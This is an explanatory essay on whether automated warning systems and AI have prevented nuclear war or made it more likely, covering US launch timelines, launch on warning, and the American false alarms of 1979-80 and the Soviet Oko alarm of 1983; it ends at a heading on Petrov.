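# Whether automated and AI systems have prevented nuclear war or made it more likely

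## The two claims and the systems they are about

Nuclear-armed states use machines to watch for missile attacks and to help their leaders respond. In early warning, satellites and radars detect launches, and computers sort and combine the data. In decision support, software shows commanders the state of their own forces and the options open to them. Both are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons or withholds it. The United States put its first missile-warning radars into service in the early 1960s and its Defense Support Program satellites, which look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust, about a decade later. Most of the machines in this history follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. AI in today's sense, meaning systems that learn patterns from data, came much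 later, and specialists disagree about how much the nuclear field has adopted it.

People make two opposite claims about automated and AI systems. One is that they have prevented nuclear war, because an attacker can no longer count on surprise and a leader can check an alarm before acting on it. The other is that they have made it more likely, because a system that can detect an attack, such as a satellite, can also raise a false alarm and leave very little time to check it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, reports that many experts expect AI to improve early warning and arms control monitoring, but judges that the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, would probably outweigh these benefits. Slovic and Lin (2026) go further in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to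 start a nuclear war*, arguing that today's AI could start one by amplifying blind spots in human judgement, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information.

### What "prevented" and "raised the risk" can mean

The claim that machines prevented nuclear war may mean that they deterred an attack by removing the element of surprise. The Space Review, a magazine on space history and policy, holds that the first Defense Support Program satellites eased Cold War tension by making a Soviet surprise attack much less likely. Four of them had detected 1,014 missile launches by the middle of 1973. *Missile Early Warning*, a history on Military.com, goes further and credits the satellites with "completely removing" any chance of a successful surprise attack by ballistic missile. Even if that is right, a surprise attack by cruise missile might still succeed. In *The U.S. Nuclear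 Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer who became a well-informed critic of American launch procedures, expected stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast to escape detection for their whole flight.

"Prevented" can also mean that a machine corrected a false alarm. Radar detects missiles by bouncing radio waves off them, and infrared satellites detect their heat, so a fault or unusual natural event that causes an error in one will not usually affect the other. The Space Review describes the satellites as a check on radar for this reason, useful against both surprise attacks and false alarms.

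The last meaning is that a machine gave leaders a reason to wait. A president who expects better information in five minutes, or who is sure of being able to retaliate whatever happens, can hold fire. *Missile Early Warning* says satellites increased response time from eight minutes to more than 20 in some cases. Whether the extra time leads to restraint depends on how the leader uses it.

"Raised the risk" covers at least four things: false alarms, pressure to decide faster, misplaced trust in machines, and exposure of the other side's second-strike force. Pressure to decide faster can come from the weapons as well as from the warning system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that gliding hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut a leader's decision time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to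 under ten. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement automation bias, and Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. Exposing a second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and hit back, could raise the risk even without a false alarm. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines, their owner would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to strike first.

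These meanings concern different ways a nuclear war could start. Roughly, the chance of nuclear war in a given year is the chance of a deliberate attack plus the chance of a launch by mistake. A warning satellite may lower the first and raise the second. People often wrongly treat evidence that it deters surprise attack as an answer to the worry about false alarms, or a list of false alarms as proof that deterrence failed.

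### From a missile launch to a leader's decision

The times in the table come from Blair's minute-by-minute account of what would happen in the United States if Russia launched land-based missiles at it. The column on machines draws mainly on *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. NORAD is the American-Canadian command that watches for attack, and STRATCOM commands American nuclear forces.

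| Minutes after launch | What happens | The machines' part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot exhaust | Automatic detection and transmission | None yet |
| By 4 | NORAD and STRATCOM teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | Software compares the data with preset thresholds | Officers judge the result |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and set up a conference | Automatic reports on the readiness of nuclear forces | Staff find the president and advisers |
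| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options | Decision support: options and their likely consequences | The commander makes a recommendation |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Computers update the predicted impact areas | Warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Updated displays | The president decides, with or without advice |
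| 17–22 | The Pentagon war room sends the order and crews authenticate it | Pre-programmed message composition | The president proves identity by code |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Launch sequence | No recall possible |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | | |

This sequence is mostly automated at the start and end, while people handle the middle, including the decision to launch. Software shapes nearly everything the president hears before deciding, and it helps carry out the order quickly once the president gives it.

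The main American safeguard is independent confirmation, also known as dual phenomenology, in which two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must agree. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence, though, the president has already been called and briefed by the time the radars detect anything. The two accounts are consistent only if "alert" means the confirmed finding of an attack and the first call to the president is made on less evidence.

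The rule relies on multiplying probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor gives a convincing false reading in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in eleven years. If the failures are independent, both sensors will give false readings in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years. This calculation no longer holds if both streams of data run through one computer and that computer is the source of the error. Something like this happened in the American alarm of 1979, when a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike ended up in a live warning computer, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Checking the raw satellite data instead of the computer's output resolved the alarm.

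Estimates of how much time a president would have to think vary. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two to three minutes at best, von Hippel's *The Author Responds* (2024) gives less than ten, and an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives at most twelve. Part of the difference seems to come from when the count starts. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes of deliberation, from minute 10 to minute 17. But if the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, the president has two minutes to decide after learning of the confirmation, which is close to Lewis's figure.

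The president might also have to decide without advisers. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, in exercises and in real situations, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. Another edition of *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes an interview in which the retired general Michael Hayden said, "The system is designed for speed and decisiveness," and added that it wasn't made for debate. Mistakes can also happen when orders are passed on. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent on a practice launch order as a real one.

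### Launch on warning

Most of this hurry comes from launch on warning, an option in American planning to fire back after sensors have detected an attack but before the warheads land. American planners also speak of launch under attack. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically, though the air force's bomber and missile command used "under attack" only for a launch that waits for confirmation. The option exists because land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so an attack may destroy them if they stay there. According to War on the Rocks, a security-policy site, the posture dates to 1979, and the launch itself takes at least five minutes, which leaves about 25 minutes for detection, assessment, reaching the president and deciding.

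The argument for launch on warning is that it deters attack. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental research institute, the physicist Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the mere possibility of launch on warning made a Soviet attack on American missile fields "relatively risky and unattractive". The silos might be empty by the time the Soviet warheads arrived. As defence secretary under President Carter, Brown then supported putting the option into the war plan. The Reagan administration's position was that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would keep Soviet planners unsure about it.

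Objections to launching on warning start from the fact that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled after a false alarm. Analysts on the National Security Council's planning board made this point around 1960, during the "missile gap" scare, and doubted that any warning system would be reliable enough to justify firing a missile. William Odom, a White House official, made the same complaint in 1979 about the systems then in service and added that the retaliation would hit "empty Soviet silos". Paul Nitze, a veteran of American nuclear policy, thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Such a crisis is also when an attack is most likely and a leader is most inclined to believe the alarm.

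A country can also protect its ability to retaliate by having weapons that an attack can't destroy. By one witness's account, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to make sure that enough survived. In 1962 he turned down the air force's plan for warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning matter less. Submarines at sea serve the same purpose as the silos. In Blair's timeline they begin firing at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, so they don't need the president to decide before the warheads arrive. By this reasoning, an AI system that could locate submarines would weaken a leader's best reason to wait.

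How dangerous a false alarm is therefore depends on how a government plans to respond to a real one. A false alarm can start a war if the government plans to launch on warning, but causes only some frightening minutes if it plans to ride out the attack before retaliating. Better warning systems have also encouraged governments to consider launch on warning. The National Security Archive describes the doctrine entering American policy discussion and crew training as the new satellites came into use. The Soviet record is thin, but planners there at first ruled the doctrine out because their warning systems were too poor, and Blair argued that it became central once those systems improved. A sensor that produces fewer false alarms may still increase the danger if a government responds by relying on it for more.

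### Fixed rules and learned patterns

A rule-based system follows rules that someone wrote in advance. Saltini and colleagues describe missile-warning software that generates an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a large enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. An engineer can read the rule, explain why it triggered an alert and change it. In machine learning, the engineer supplies examples and a training procedure that adjusts many numerical weights until the output fits the examples. The resulting system may detect patterns that nobody would have thought to write down, but it is hard to explain why it gave a particular answer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises this problem with neural networks.

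The two kinds of system also tend to fail in different ways. A rule-based system often fails because it applies a sound rule to bad input or because a component breaks. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes an alarm in which one failed chip made the displays show random numbers of attacking missiles. A learned system can fail even when every part works, because the situation doesn't resemble the examples it learned from. AI Frontiers emphasises that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to letting AI advise on nuclear strategy. It is a weaker objection to using AI for launch detection, since satellites have recorded thousands of real launches. But those launches came from tests, space programmes and regional wars, and no sensor has ever recorded a massive nuclear attack, the event the system exists to recognise.

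Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, where it would combine data from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys, spot unusual activity and suggest courses of action. So it would be used in the minutes before the president decides, as older software already is, and a person would still give the order. That person might not be able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one in seven minutes.

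### What evidence of prevention would require

The claim that a machine prevented a nuclear war is counterfactual, and it is true only if three conditions hold: people with the authority and the means to launch were on their way to doing so, the machine stopped them, and no later barrier would have stopped them.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. The 1979 alarm comes closest to a case of prevention by machine. *False alarm, nuclear danger* describes accidental war as "averted" because none of the satellites showed a launch. The satellites supplied the data, so a machine did contribute, although people had to check it. If nobody had checked, radar operators would still have had empty screens, officers might have wondered why the Soviet Union was attacking that morning, and a president would still have had to give the order to launch. The satellites prevented war only if every one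 of these other checks would have failed. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Sydney, applies the same reasoning to the Soviet alarm of 1983: even if the warning had been passed up, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond.

Claims that a machine raised the risk of nuclear war are easier to support than claims that one prevented it, because a probability can rise without anything happening. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road has raised the risk of a crash. For the same reason, such claims are easy to exaggerate. If the first officer to see a false alarm dismissed it, the alarm added to the danger, but perhaps very little.

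No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and warning systems have operated for most of that time, but this record is weak evidence about how likely nuclear war was. If the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, *p*, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be (1 − *p*)^81. That is 92% for a yearly risk of one in a thousand, and still 44% for one in a hundred. The yearly risk would have to reach about 3.6% before the chance of 81 years without nuclear war fell to one in twenty. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because a full-scale war would leave few people to observe it.

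We can learn even less from the record about what the machines contributed. There were no missile-warning radars for roughly the first fifteen years, and almost no working warning satellites for the first twenty-five. After that, satellites, submarines, hotlines and arms treaties were all in place together, so their effects are hard to separate, and we have no Cold War without the machines for comparison. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, face the same problem in explaining why no Cold War proxy war grew into direct war between great powers. They interpret this as "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of continuously high risk", and attribute it to communication between the two sides, having hours to decide, patrons' loose control over their proxies, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They don't list warning machines,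 although that doesn't show the machines were useless.

### Whether anyone credits AI with averting a nuclear war

No named official, company or scholar is known to have claimed that an AI system has already averted a nuclear war. Someone may have done so, perhaps in a company announcement, but the specialists quoted here neither make this claim nor rebut it. The claim would be hard to support. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun. Neither source describes an AI system that was in use during a real alarm.

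The claims people do make are weaker, and most are about sensors. In *DSP satellites*, written for an air force public affairs office, Meadors (2015) reported that Michael Guetlein, then the US Air Force colonel who ran the infrared warning satellite programme, called infrared warning "the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence". The Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, holds that every strategy for averting nuclear war begins with knowing whether one is under attack. Both credit warning satellites with deterrence, but neither names an attack that the satellites stopped.

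The claims about AI concern the future. In a statement that Saltini and colleagues quote, OpenAI says its work with American nuclear laboratories will support their efforts at "reducing the risk of nuclear war". In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) suggests that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, and insists that the decision to use nuclear weapons cannot pass to a computer.

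When people credit anyone or anything with stopping a nuclear war, they name a person. For the 1983 alarm, they name the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have judged as he did. In February 2026, President Trump told American lawmakers that India and Pakistan would have had a nuclear war in May 2025 without his intervention. Kumar (2026), in *'India-Pakistan Would Have Been in a Nuclear War'*, reports this claim alongside India's denial that any third party played a role.

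## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Several times between October 1979 and June 1980, American warning systems reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. Declassified military chronologies and memos to the president, together with an inquiry two senators published at the time, document the worst of these alarms almost minute by minute. All the machines involved were rule-based systems that sorted data, filled in message forms and drove displays.

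### How a warning reached the command posts

Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the senators' inquiry, describes two routes by which data reached them. The warning satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which detect missiles fired from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other sensors, including the northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), sent theirs only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and passed the results on. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's results against direct data for an attack from submarines, but had only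 NORAD's results for the northern radars.

NORAD also sent a continuous test message down the same lines to confirm they were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles.

When data looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started some precautions to keep forces from being destroyed on the ground. The president joined only at the third level, the "missile attack conference". Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Officers called another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 because a detection might threaten North America. There were four threat assessment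 conferences in those eighteen months, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

Two years earlier, President Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1978), had given him a much smaller number. *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* reported seven false alarms since the BMEWS radars began operating in 1960, and said NORAD's commander had put "no" confidence in any of them. The two counts evidently measure different things, and the seven presumably exclude anything the duty officers dismissed as routine.

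Many false alarms begin with a sensor correctly detecting something that is not an attack. In October 1960, echoes from the moon reached the BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland and led to a report of a missile attack. People had no warning satellites to check the report against, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says they quickly understood it was false. Its account comes from Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a history written for the Pentagon.

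The first of the four threat assessment conferences had a similar cause. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo detected a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was on the conference call and wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three west coast radars had indicated, "with high confidence", an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He added that, under the rules, the duty officer should have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers considered doing so.

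Equipment faults were the other source of false alarms. NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications gear might send false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

### 9 November 1979: a test scenario on the live display

On 9 November 1979 the display at NORAD showed a mass missile raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The fullest official account is a top-secret report to President Carter from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). At first the NORAD staff could not tell that the attack was simulated, and they began the alerting procedures for a real one. Their computer system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended.

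The attack was part of a test scenario. Press reports at the time said that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and this is still the usual explanation. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack, which was being used to test NORAD's new 427M computers, had somehow reached the live display. NORAD spent four months trying to find out how. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), then told the air force chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

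People, rather than a computer, caught the error by checking the display against the direct lines from the sensors. According to Brown, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that the data contained anomalies that a real mass attack would not produce. The satellites, their transmission links and the radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected nothing from submarines. The Pentagon had called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

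By then ten fighter aircraft had taken off, along with the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would control American forces in a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no American nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a reason to play the alarm down, but his version is more likely because the National Security Archive's narrative of that day also mentions only the fighters and the command aircraft. Brown's figure of six minutes is less certain. It is hard to reconcile with the headline of a later Archive posting, which says that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that after eight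 minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway".

The underlying problem was that NORAD tested new software on the computer it used to detect attacks. It had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) blamed poor management more broadly. GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* found that the air force had begun the computer upgrade in 1968, had tried to adapt inadequate machines, and did not expect to reach initial operational capability until November 1981. The new system had nevertheless come on line in 1979.

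Brown assured Carter that a new rule had eliminated any chance of a repeat by barring anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning to everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980 a computer at a Pave Paws site not yet in service matched a simulated target to a real one, and that on 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A general was monitoring both tests, the staff recognised the error at once each time, and no forces reacted.

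The Soviet leadership learned of the November alarm from the American press, if not before. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. But Marshal Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet affairs, wrote in a memo for the State Department (1979) that such alerts were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Washington would be concerned too if it heard of a similar alarm on the Soviet side. The *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO told diplomats how to explain the alarm to allies who were about to vote on new nuclear missiles for Europe.

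### 3 and 6 June 1980: a failed chip

The first alarm of 1980 came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began to look for the cause, and nobody alerted any forces.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the same screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's first report to Carter on the June alarms. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, in less than two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered the crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. His instructions required this on any indication of attack, because arriving missiles would destroy aircraft still on the ground.

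The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, this time attributed to the BMEWS radars. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all listed as already landed.

Officers at all four posts decided within minutes that the data were false. They explained to the senators' investigators that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference automatically triggered precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off and left the ground after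 NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. In Washington the president's command aircraft taxied into position and waited, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), NORAD's chronology, adds that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported indications of an attack, which could have been taken as confirmation. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

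NORAD then installed a software trap to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June arrangement to see whether the fault would recur. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and the crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported at once that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written the same day, noted that the alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference and that the president's command aircraft had not moved.

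Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. The chip inserted the digit 2 at random into test messages that were supposed to contain only zeros, so 000 missiles became 002 or 200, and the position of the 2 varied between lines. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed blank. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

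The evidence that the chip was the cause is good but incomplete. Several contractors and laboratories examined it, and one of them, Ford Aerospace, named it as the cause. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test. The chip could have caused a false alarm only because NORAD's test message looked like an attack warning. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a display of its outgoing traffic. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents that the receiver recalculates to detect changed digits. SAC changed its rules so that, under most conditions, its duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

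The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. He recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles on the way, and rang again to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling the president when a third call changed his mind by reporting that other warning systems showed no launches. He had let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979 in its 2012 account, while Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm came in the middle of the night, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip inserting 2s would produce. Gates's mention of exercise tapes points to November, so he may have merged the two alarms. If the story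 is accurate in substance, a false alarm came closer to the president than the conference records suggest.

### What a second sensor does to the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a satellite that detects no launch can be stronger evidence than a screen full of missiles. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 moments without an attack.

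Out of ten million such moments, an attack would be under way in 100, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so an officer who sees one should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. Although the sensor is accurate, false alarms far outnumber real ones because attacks are so rare.

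A second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and, by coincidence, about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is 98 in 108, or about 91%. When only the first does, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, because one real attack remains among nearly 10,000 false alarms. This is the reasoning behind independent confirmation, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a fundamental and critical feature of the American system. In November and June, officers were right to disbelieve a warning on one display because the sensors had detected no attack.

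The 91% holds only if the two sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that some of the false alarms come from a shared computer and so appear on both sensors at once, while each sensor's overall false alarm rate stays at 1 in 1,000.

| Share of false alarms that come from the common computer | Chance of a real attack when both sensors appear to report one |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
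| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | 1% |

If a fault that affects both reports causes just one false alarm in a hundred, the second report loses about half its value. If all the false alarms start in the computer, the second report adds nothing to the first.

On 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed submarine-launched missiles and then a far larger attack attributed to the BMEWS radars. A single chip had produced both reports, but someone who looked only at that screen might have thought that one set of sensors had confirmed another. SAC could check the first report against direct data from the satellites and Pave Paws, but it had no direct line to the BMEWS radars and had to ask NORAD about the second.

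The starting odds of an attack matter as much as the sensors. In a severe crisis, an officer might reasonably think that the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 100. With the same sensors, one alarm would then raise that chance to 91%, and a second sensor that detected nothing would lower it only to about 9%, which no government would find reassuring. The same evidence that settles the question when tensions are low may leave a president in serious doubt during a confrontation.

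### Whether redundancy causes accidents

Engineers usually protect a system by adding redundancy, such as second sensors and backup computers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that redundancy can itself cause accidents. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", according to which serious failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Each added safeguard is another part that can fail and that interacts with the others in ways the designers did not foresee. It can also hide faults and make an organisation confident enough to take more risk.

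The June alarms fit this argument closely. The false numbers travelled in a message sent only to show that the lines were working. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off because of a conference that an officer had called to end the alarm. Even the first remedy created a risk. NORAD moved to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and Brown told Carter that all the command centres would now receive the same information. That removed the suspect part, but disagreement between the centres had been one of the clues that the June data were false, and a fault in the backup could have shown them all the same convincing attack.

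Sagan also objects that officials blamed the alarms on a 46-cent chip and a wrong tape, which makes each one look like an isolated slip. He thinks the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. He also thinks they could have ended worse, for instance if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if political tension had been higher. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failed, Soviet submarine crews fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. One of them produced an unusual projection of where it might land, which led to the third threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites would have detected launches, and officers would have had to work out which of the missiles on their screens were real.

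Officials replied that the safeguards had worked every time. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people correctly evaluated the false information the electronics produced and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since an attack would have required many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, advised Carter to say that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. More recently, Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses the senators' findings to argue against people who cite the alarms as a reason to scrap land-based missiles.

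Another of Brown's arguments counts in favour of the warning systems. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning allowed it to keep them on the ground, provided crews reacted to every indication of attack, however unlikely. Brown pointed out that starting the engines on a few false alarms was far less drastic than the constant airborne alert it replaced. Sagan's supporters could answer that this fits the pattern Sagan describes, in which an organisation comes to depend on a safeguard and then has to respond to its errors. Both points seem right, and relying on warning was probably still an improvement on airborne alert.

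The official reply is persuasive as an account of what happened. No president was deliberating and nobody with the authority to launch was about to do so, which also means that the absence of missile detections by satellites did not prevent a war. The reply is much weaker as a forecast. Suppose each threat assessment conference had the same independent chance of ending in disaster. Four safe outcomes in a row would still have had at least a one in twenty chance of occurring if that risk were as high as about 53%. For the 147 display conferences about possible threats in the same period, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2% each. Hardly anyone believes the true risks were so high, but that belief rests on knowledge of how the system worked, and the run of safe outcomes adds little support.

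Brown was also less confident in private. In his first June report he told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his trust in the computers, that he considered the situation "very serious", and that the Pentagon should make its fixes with as little publicity as possible. He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

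The American safeguards that worked could not control how Soviet officers interpreted American bombers starting their engines. When journalists asked in June 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a defence official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring and that the computers at NORAD and the other commands still did not process data identically. None of the four threat assessment conferences had taken place during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a more dangerous time.

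## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. On 25 January 1995, a Russian warning radar detected a rocket off Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile but was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Both systems were rule-based.

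There is much less evidence about the Soviet alarms than about the American ones. Podvig (2025), a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, found almost no documents on Soviet accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. One semi-official history dates the 1983 alarm to July, probably by mistake, and mentions a "stern conversation" afterwards between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

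### How the Oko satellites detected launches

The 1983 alarm came from a satellite system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Its satellites carried infrared telescopes to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American silos. Sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground is also bright in the infrared, so the designers tried to keep the sunlit Earth out of the telescopes' view. Each satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle from high above northern Europe, so that a rising missile would soon stand out against black space.

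Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes the orbits of the Soviet early-warning satellites. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day, at altitudes from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. It could watch the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several could watch the same fields at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. The system went on combat duty in 1982 with seven satellites, and Podvig's launch records suggest that seven were working in September 1983.

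Filters in front of the sensors gave further protection. *False alarm, nuclear danger* infers that they admitted only a narrow band of infrared, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine strongly. The same gases in cold air absorb these wavelengths, which removes much of the reflected sunlight but also hides the missile until it reaches a height of 10 to 15 km in the shorter band or 30 to 40 km in the longer one. The designers therefore gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms.

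The same article offers an informed guess, based on the date and the orbit rather than the satellite's own data, about how sunlight got through anyway. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. There were probably high clouds over Montana, above much of the absorbing air. Near the autumn equinox, such clouds could act as mirrors, sending far more light towards the satellite than clouds normally scatter. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer reported five launches, one after another.

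The sunlight set off the alarm because the computers on the ground failed to recognise it. Podvig blames software that could not handle reflections properly, and RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, also reports that a program meant to filter them out failed.

### What Petrov saw and what he reported

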